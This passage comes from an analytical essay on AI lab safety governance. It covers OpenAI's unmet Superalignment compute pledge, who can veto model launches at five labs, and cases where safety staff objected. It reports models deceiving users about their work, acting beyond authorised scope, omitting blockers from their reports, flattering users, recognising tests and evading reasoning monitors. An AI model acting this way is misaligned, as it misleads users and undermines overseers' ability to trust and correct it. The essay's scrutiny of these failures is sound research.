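Leike resigned in May 2024. CNN (2024) reported that he wrote publicly that he had disagreed with the leadership's "core priorities" until he reached a breaking point, and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His testimony deserves weight because he ran the team and put his name to it. Criticism was also risky at the time, since OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who disparaged it. Altman said that OpenAI had never used the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. But Leike did not say what share of the chips his team had received.

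The claim that OpenAI missed its target rests mostly on anonymous sources. Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They wanted anonymity because they feared for their jobs or their equity. As a result, readers can't tell which of them had seen a budget and which had heard about it from colleagues. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, so there was no company figure to compare with their accounts.

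Two years later, The New Yorker reported that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. Tech Brew and others repeated the figure without adding new sources, and some of the four may also have spoken to Kahn.

This figure is different from the 1% to 2% or so calculated above, which is the share a fully delivered pledge would have shrunk to by the end of 2025, long after the team was gone. If OpenAI's compute grew steadily during 2024, the total in mid-May was about 0.3 gigawatts, and the full 0.04 gigawatts would have been about 13% of it. One or two percent of 0.3 gigawatts is only 1.5% to 3% of the 2023 base. That is well below 20% a year and also below the 5% reading, so it is consistent only with the back-loaded reading.

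The chips also differed in quality. A researcher on the team told The New Yorker that most of its compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If the team had 1.5% of the company's chips, and those chips ran at a third of the average speed, it would have had about 0.5% of the computing power. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

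Taken together, this is good evidence that the team received much less than a fifth, though the exact percentage is less certain. Nobody has publicly offered a higher figure for the team itself, and Leike's complaint fits the anonymous accounts. The strongest objection to the charge of a broken promise is that the chips were never meant for this team alone.

### OpenAI's reply

In July 2024 five US senators (US Senate, 2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its promise and what steps it was taking to do so. If it did not plan to, they asked what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Bloomberg reported no figure for how much compute the company had delivered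 so far. The next day, in a post quoted by NDTV, Altman said the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

The 1% to 2% figure doesn't prove by itself that OpenAI broke its word, since it leaves out whatever compute other teams used on the same problem. When OpenAI announced the new team, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike also told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". Another team that was good at running methods at large scale might have used much of it.

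But the problem was superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety. OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and prevent their misuse. Leike also separated the two, telling Filan that aligning the company's current models had moved to other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. That work also made ChatGPT a better product. If OpenAI can count all of it towards the 20%, it may be able to keep its promise with work it would have done anyway. And if it was meeting the target with superintelligence alignment research elsewhere in the company, it is hard to see why it kept refusing chips to the team it had set up to do that research.

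Altman's post also omitted the words "secured to date". A reader would naturally take it to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI had at any given time. By the end of 2024, that would have been 0.12 gigawatts, three times the amount in the original pledge. But the senators had dropped the same words from their question and asked about AI safety in general, so OpenAI was partly answering in their terms.

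The company's priorities had also shifted. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that, in Kahn's summary, emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future ones safe. A company can have good reasons to change its mind about which research is useful, but it can then revise its pledge openly, without suggesting that the pledge covered everything from the beginning.

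### Promised chips and delivered chips

Safety budgets can still be good evidence of commitment if the lab delivers them. OpenAI's critics object that the compute didn't arrive. If the team had been running experiments on 0.04 gigawatts of good chips since 2023, the company would have been giving up compute worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with no product to show for it. Few careless labs would do that, so outsiders would have been right to be impressed, whether or not the team could block a launch.

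Announcing a compute pledge is much easier than delivering the compute. Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool", so OpenAI got at least part of the benefit as soon as it made the promise, while most of the compute was due later. Promises to slow down have the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached certain danger lines. Those pledges didn't involve safety budgets, so the problem seems to be trusting promises of any kind.

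The episode does support the critics in another way, because the Superalignment team lacked the authority to secure its own budget. Executives with other priorities could reduce its allocation by repeatedly refusing its requests, without announcing anything or repealing the pledge. Altman might have avoided this by endowing a prize for alignment research, an idea he had discussed, according to The New Yorker, before he came to favour an in-house team in the spring of 2023. Quarterly budget decisions wouldn't have affected money in an outside endowment, but the winners might not have had access to OpenAI's chips or unreleased models, which the research needed.

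Later spending pledges vary in how easily an outsider could check them. In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on children and AI (OpenAI, *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*). The recipient is named and can confirm whether the money has arrived. But at the annualised revenue Friar gives for 2025, more than $20 billion, OpenAI takes in that much in under an hour, so the payment is weak evidence of what it would sacrifice.

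The 20% monitoring overhead that Constantin reported in August 2026 is a far bigger expense. OpenAI has to pay it whenever the monitored work runs, so it can't put the expense off until a fourth year. Outsiders still have to take the company's word for the percentage and how much of its work the monitoring covers.

Outsiders can't calculate a lab's safety share from public estimates either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers the total compute of five leading developers, but combines research, training and running models for customers. It provides the denominator but doesn't show how many of the chips went to safety.

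OpenAI could have made a promise that outsiders could check. For example, it could have promised superintelligence alignment work a stated number of a particular chip, around the clock, for four years from October 2023. It could also have carried unused hours over to the next quarter and let an outside auditor read the usage logs. McGrew and Murati would then have had much less to decide, and a shortfall would have become known within months, without anyone having to resign or speak to a reporter anonymously.

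## Who can stop a launch under the labs' written rules

OpenAI's executives could refuse chips to the Superalignment team without breaking any written rule, but launches are subject to more rules. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Besides listing precautions, some of these frameworks specify who examines the evidence on a model and who makes the final decision.

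The labs' written rules can establish only formal authority, because the same framework could apply whether a chief executive always follows the safety staff's advice or never reads it.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. When OpenAI (2026) announced a separate legal document thirteen months later, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the "High" level makes an existing route to such harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the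 "Critical" level could create a new route, so OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. Until the company has worked out what those safeguards would be, it is supposed to halt further development.

The model in the earlier example can guide a novice through breaking into a hospital's network. Testers first run automated evaluations on it and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the report and judges whether the model has reached High for cybersecurity. If the results don't settle the question, the group can ask for slower and more expensive tests, such as having human experts try to get dangerous help out of the model.

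If the model has reached High, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend launch, ask for more tests of the protections, or find them inadequate and suggest conditions under which a launch would be acceptable. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone he designates. That person makes the go/no-go decision and may accept the remaining risk even if the SAG finds the protections inadequate.

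The SAG can't hold up a launch by refusing to give an opinion either. OpenAI states that leadership may decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, so a chief executive tired of a member's objections could choose not to reappoint them.

The SAG does make a few decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also settles disagreements about whether the framework covers a model. This matters because a model outside the framework skips the whole procedure. If a product team insists its new agent is a minor update and the SAG disagrees, the team can't avoid the tests, although it may still be allowed to launch afterwards.

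It is not entirely clear how far the SAG counts as safety staff. The framework describes a "cross-functional" group of OpenAI leaders, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a team of internal safety leaders. The framework doesn't name the members or reserve seats for full-time safety staff. The framework is also vague about who does the testing. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version set up a dedicated Preparedness team, but the 2025 text mostly uses "we" and "our team". OpenAI could therefore rearrange its preparedness staff in the summer of 2026 without having to change the release procedure.

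An employee who disagrees with a launch can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, and can report a suspected violation of the framework. But the framework allows the chief executive to reject the SAG's advice, so doing so is not a violation. The employee would then need the board to overrule him. Under the 2025 text, the board's SSC can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision.

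### How OpenAI's board committee gained a veto

The SSC began with much less power. OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May 2024, about two weeks after disbanding the Superalignment team. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, who ran the company the committee was supposed to check. Five employees also had seats, among them the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and could only make recommendations to the full board.

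In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman and the five employees on the original committee lost their seats. The new committee shared with the full board the authority to delay a release. Safety staff therefore had seats while the committee could only advise and lost them when it gained some power over launches, which left nobody who tested the models with a vote. There is a reasonable case for removing them, because an employee who reports to the chief executive can't judge his decisions independently.

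The next change came from outside the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to restructure its business as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could have opposed the plan because under state law she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. She reviewed the plan for a year, coordinating with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who made his own agreement with OpenAI at the same time.

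The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what Jennings obtained in return for not objecting. The SSC stays with the nonprofit and can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The announcement gives this power to the committee, without mentioning the full board, and names nobody who can reverse its decision. That makes it a veto, which is a stronger power than Kolter's phrase "request delays" suggests.

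The agreement also partly separates the committee from the business. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, but he may observe its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The other members may serve on both boards. When safety is at issue, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit appoints those directors and can remove them.

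OpenAI can't quietly withdraw this veto, which makes it better evidence of commitment than the SAG's place in a company policy. Jennings is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, and she could presumably sue if OpenAI broke the agreement. But the right to notice doesn't let her block a change. The nonprofit's board presumably still chooses the committee's members, so it could try to replace them if it disliked their decisions.

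The attorneys general gave none of this power to OpenAI's safety staff. They also left some doubt about whether the SSC can halt the use of models that OpenAI uses only internally. The SSC oversees both the development and deployment of models, but the sentence about halting refers to releases. The SSC could perhaps have required a stronger sandbox before the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, but it is less clear whether it could have stopped the tests.

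Microsoft had a role of its own through the Deployment Safety Board, which it set up with OpenAI to review models before deployment.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework leaves out

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties. It is both the safety framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a public summary for the European Union's code of practice. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so an outsider might hope to find the release procedure in this one.

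The SAG appears in only three places in the document. Its recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, outside experts may help it assess a proposed deployment, and it is one of several parties that can propose changes to the document. OpenAI doesn't say who sits on the group or who appoints them, and it doesn't say that the chief executive can overrule them. It also doesn't say who approves a model, only that one whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved".

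OpenAI's newer document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which answers these questions. The information is therefore public, and OpenAI may have left it out only to avoid repeating it. But OpenAI wrote the appendix as a voluntary policy and the newer document as a legal one. It isn't clear that a regulator could hold the company to the SAG's role just because the newer document cites the appendix.

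The two documents also cover different harms. The legal framework includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, which is far less than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. A model might create a risk of the smaller kind without reaching High in any tracked category. The SAG's procedure applies to the larger harms. For the smaller ones, OpenAI only has to document a justification informed by the advice of the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate". If that phrase applies to the SAG as well as the experts, OpenAI could write the justification without consulting the SAG.

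Internal use also gets less attention. The legal framework covers it "in some cases", where a model might circumvent human oversight. The Preparedness Framework goes further by covering significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the capability frontier.

### Anthropic's two signatures

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide what the company may develop or deploy. Company experts first assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Amodei and the officer then receive the draft and the criticism, decide whether the assessment is good enough, and base their decision on it. Afterwards they send the decision to the board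 and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the strongest formal position of any employee in the two companies' policies. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, and oversees whether safety work gets enough resources. If a launch requires approval from both the officer and the chief executive, the officer can block it by withholding approval. Anthropic has no published rule for what happens when the two disagree, and its policy does not specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can do both, they could replace an officer who blocks a launch.

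In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A cofounder is harder to overrule than an ordinary evaluator, and probably has more authority than the policy alone would give. But Kaplan is also a senior executive with a personal stake in the company, so his appointment didn't make the decision much more independent of management.

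Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not for each launch. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model it uses only internally, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, so employees may have been using the model for weeks by then. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on a review before internal deployment, but the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't describe that review or name anyone who can use it to stop a model.

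The board and the Trust get a real vote in one situation. Both must approve the Risk Report if what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in its decision. In this analysis, Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own put the world at high risk, but argues for going ahead because competitors' models are just as dangerous and its own adds little. A check is sensible here because the argument is convenient for any company that wants to launch. But the chief executive and the officer seem to decide, at least initially, how large a role the argument played.

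The Trust is more independent than most bodies in this field. Its trustees hold no equity in the company, and it picks its own new members, most recently Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, in July (Anthropic, 2026). It can also appoint directors to Anthropic's board. In April, it gained regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the right to approve the reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). None of these lets the Trust stop a launch directly.

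Anthropic must arrange an outside review without being asked only if the Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't properly judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. That happens if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles its normal pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. If a normal year makes training nine times more effective, counting both extra compute and better algorithms, a year at double pace would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

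Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who judge whether the company has crossed the threshold, also propose changes to it. The board approves those changes after consulting the Trust.

On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But the rule on outside reviews depends on whether a model is highly capable, so a literal reading might still exempt a company that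 has announced that it met the threshold.

Anthropic let the evaluation organisation METR examine part of its August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not change Anthropic's determination. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

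Anthropic employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one recipient must be an executive outside the officer's chain of command. A report about the officer can go to a board member. As at OpenAI, this process helps an evaluator who thinks someone broke a rule, but offers little to one who thinks Amodei followed the procedure and made a bad decision. Anthropic does share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, so an objector could try to persuade some well-informed colleagues.

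### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy also required the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This promise stayed in the company's rules for more than two years and did not depend on anyone's judgement about competitors. Under an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". That wording leaves room for a stopgap, but Anthropic still had to reach an acceptable level of risk whatever its rivals did.

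Version 3.0 removed that obligation on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now keeps two lists, one of precautions it plans to take itself and one of more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every developer does, so a careful lab that stops while the others continue may not make anyone safer. The least careful labs would set the pace, and the lab that stopped would lose its influence on policy and its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI had made a similar reservation in April 2025. It may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided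 that OpenAI announces the change publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Heidy Khlaaf, quoted earlier, replied that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". Her complaint has some force even for a reader who accepts the company's reasoning. A lab gives up little by promising to pause if every other lab would pause too. The old promise was evidence of commitment because it applied when rivals kept going and Anthropic had much to lose by stopping. Anthropic has now exempted that case. Every other lab can use the same argument and cite its rivals as the reason to continue.

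Anthropic still makes two firm commitments to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic may seldom have the evidence to trigger either commitment, because several labs are close to the frontier and some are secretive. If it learns only that a rival has a better safeguard that it could copy cheaply, it promises to make a significant effort to do so, but not to delay.

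Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit, and it added a sentence to that effect in April. It did so on 30 November 2026, when it postponed a model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), the pause applies to general releases, so it doesn't necessarily limit what Anthropic's own employees use.

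In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, but adds that the company would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. He describes its recent measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Version 3.4 of the company's policy was still the latest when the policy page was updated two days after the announcement (Anthropic, 2026). A six-week delay to a leading model probably costs a good deal of revenue, so it counts as evidence of commitment. But the people who imposed the delay can also end it, and the published policy sets no test that the model has to pass in January.

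### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's rule looks stricter than OpenAI's, which lets the chief executive ignore the SAG. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Under the September 2025 version, staff write a safety case when a model reaches one of these levels, and the model can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate. That version also extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

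It is hard to tell who at Google DeepMind would make the decision. The company has referred to several bodies, including a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council. In 2025 the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, co-chaired the first with Helen King, who led the company's responsibility work, and the cofounder Shane Legg led the second. The framework doesn't specify which council handles which model, how its members settle a disagreement, or whether Google's chief executive can reverse the outcome. Google DeepMind also has no counterpart to OpenAI's nonprofit, so the only outside directors an objector could turn to are those of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

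Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sets clear consequences for risky models but specifies little about who applies them. Meta would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk level, and would keep a high-risk model inside the company until it had reduced the danger. Researchers inside and outside Meta contribute to the risk assessment, and unnamed senior decision-makers review it. The framework gives no safety team a right to object formally and describes no appeal to the board.

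xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied more on numbers in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It set a maximum rate at which a model may answer certain dangerous requests, for example, at less than one in twenty. A fixed limit of this kind could in principle bind executives more tightly than any committee, because anyone with the test results can see whether the model passed. xAI also planned to assign "risk owners" to areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. But it did not explain whether a risk owner could block a launch, or who would stop Musk from changing the limit the night before.

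### Who holds the powers

Safety staff hold few of these powers. OpenAI's SAG can require a review but cannot decide its outcome. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may have a veto, but the only holder discussed here is a cofounder and senior executive. Google DeepMind's councils, which executives have led, can apparently refuse a launch. The people who run the evaluations write the reports that everyone else relies on, but none of the five labs gives them a published right to stop a model. At OpenAI and Anthropic, directors and trustees hold the power to overrule the chief executive.

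The table gives the formal position, using the 2025 frameworks for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

| Body | Advisory or binding | Who appoints it | Who can override it | Covers internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Advisory on launches; final on which models the framework covers | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | Yes, for significant new agents |
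| OpenAI: chief executive or designee | Binding | Company board | SSC or board | Yes |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Binding; can halt a release | Nonprofit board, presumably | Nobody named | Oversees development; power to halt refers only to releases |
| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Binding | Board appoints the chief executive; not stated for the officer | Board or Trust, by withholding approval in marginal-risk cases | Yes, for the riskiest internal models |
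| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Binding in marginal-risk cases, alongside the board; otherwise receives reports and can request reviews | Its own trustees | Nobody named | Yes, where a Risk Report does |
| Google DeepMind: safety councils | Binding on general release | Not stated | Not stated | Partly, for large-scale use in AI research |
| Meta: senior decision-makers | Binding | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, through limits on access |
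| xAI: risk owners | Not stated | xAI | Not stated | Not stated |

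## What happened when safety staff objected

Written rules show who may hold back a model. To learn whether those people use that power, outsiders need cases in which somebody objected to a launch that others wanted. Few such cases are public, and most of them come from OpenAI, partly because its directors testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit and partly because the company had to explain several delays in the summer and autumn of 2026.

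### The board committee's two delays

Zico Kolter, who had earlier declined to say whether OpenAI's SSC had ever held up a release, testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the committee had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony from the trial transcript of 12 May 2026.

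The testimony is good evidence that the delays happened. Kolter chairs the committee and was speaking under oath, and the critics who published his words had no reason to flatter OpenAI. The critics call the news encouraging, but point out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. It is also unclear how much the delays set OpenAI back. Kolter's description would fit either a three-day wait for a test to finish or a three-month wait that let a competitor get ahead.

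Management's lack of pushback is also ambiguous. Management may accept that the committee can stop a launch, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management didn't mind. The committee had held the power to delay since September 2024, and by May 2026 OpenAI had released well over a dozen models. Two formal requests is a low rate, which could mean that most of the models were fine or that the committee was reluctant to intervene.

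The informal delays seem to have been more common than the formal requests. The committee's members are part-time directors who can't easily test a model themselves, so they withheld approval until they had seen more evidence, as Aghion and Tirole say an uninformed boss should.

One delay from those months is public. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run on their own machines, to run more safety tests. The Decoder (2025) quotes Sam Altman as writing, "We are not yet sure how long it will take us." Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, explained that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI couldn't withdraw the model once people had downloaded it. OpenAI released it on 5 August, less than four weeks later. Altman didn't say whether the committee had asked for the extra time, so it's unclear whether this delay was one of Kolter's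 two.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest public case of researchers changing a launch came on 28 September 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

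Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

An invented example shows why the two faults are worse together. A user asks the model to update a sales spreadsheet. The model finds that some figures are missing, logs in to another department's database with a password it found, copies the figures, and reports only that the spreadsheet is up to date. The user can't object to the login because they never hear about it.

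No published account names who made the decision. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes it to the company. Jain, speaking publicly for the company, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She may have made the decision herself, persuaded Altman to make it, or explained one that others had made. Under the Preparedness Framework, the choice would have been Altman's or his designee's, but a tendency to deceive users isn't among the capabilities it tracks, so OpenAI may have used another procedure. Whether the SSC took part is also unknown.

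The source is better than usual for a story of this kind because a named official described the test results on the record, but it is still the company's account of its own good behaviour. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision to other outlets only after the Journal had published. But Jain had given the Journal an interview, so this was hardly a leak that OpenAI had tried to prevent.

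Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for the decision and lists some of its downsides for the company. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI kept the base model, the expensive product of the first stage of training, and said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on it.

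OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, and it published the safety report for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It therefore gave up roughly two and a half to seven weeks of selling a better model, though GPT-6 Astra remained on sale during that time. That is a real sacrifice in a market where competitors release models every few weeks, but NPR's word "delays" describes it better than "scraps".

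### The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra's results show what OpenAI was willing to release seven weeks after it refused to release GPT-6.1. The model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a page on "Blocker Deception", which concerns how honestly a model reports the obstacles it met in its work. According to the card's main findings, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

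OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. This suggests progress on one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention something that had blocked them, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

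GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse than its released predecessor on one kind of honesty, and OpenAI launched it anyway. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because failing to mention a missing file is less serious than hiding an unauthorised login, and GPT-6.1 may have been much worse. But the card's headline comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, and without GPT-6.1's scores outsiders can't tell how much the problem had shrunk. Outsiders also can't tell whether the researchers who objected in September were satisfied in November, or objected again and were overruled.

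The tests may also make the model look better behaved than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, two versions with equal scores may behave quite differently with real customers. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

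The September objection kept one model off the market and seems to have influenced the next. But Jain's "bar" isn't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-6.2 met the same bar that GPT-6.1 had failed to meet.

### Launches that the labs narrowed or postponed

OpenAI had already postponed GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as part of its August slowdown. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay.

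By then OpenAI had confirmed a critical level of cyber capability, which it had earlier been unable to rule out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore strengthened the protections against harmful hacking, and Fortune (2026) reported that the release would have limits.

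It is disputed whether OpenAI followed its own rules here. Its Preparedness Framework said the company would update the document before any model reached a critical level, because the 2025 version didn't specify safeguards for such a model. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI designated Astra as critical without updating the framework first, and so had to improvise. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework. Either way, the company took a test result seriously enough to lose some time over it. But no public account describes anyone objecting while others wanted to go ahead, so the case is little help in judging how much authority safety staff had.

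Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 has the same limitation. Selected partners could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The company gave up general sales its own rules would have allowed, which is some evidence of commitment. But Anthropic hasn't described any disagreement between its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, or between executives and evaluators. They may all have wanted the restriction from the start, in which case the decision didn't test anyone's veto.

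### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made the opposite choice with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The best source is the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May 2025. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI had made several changes in an update, one of which based part of the model's reward on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

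The update then went through the usual checks. It did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so the testers had no score to support their concern. The company decided to launch because the users who had tried the model seemed to like it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

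The New York Times published an account less favorable to OpenAI in November 2025. According to its sources, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to flatter users and keep them talking, and staff discussed the problem in a Slack channel before the launch. OpenAI had written that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and worried more about tone and style. The difference matters because managers have a better excuse for overruling a vague misgiving than a specific and correct warning. OpenAI uses "we" throughout its account, so it doesn't identify who made the decision.

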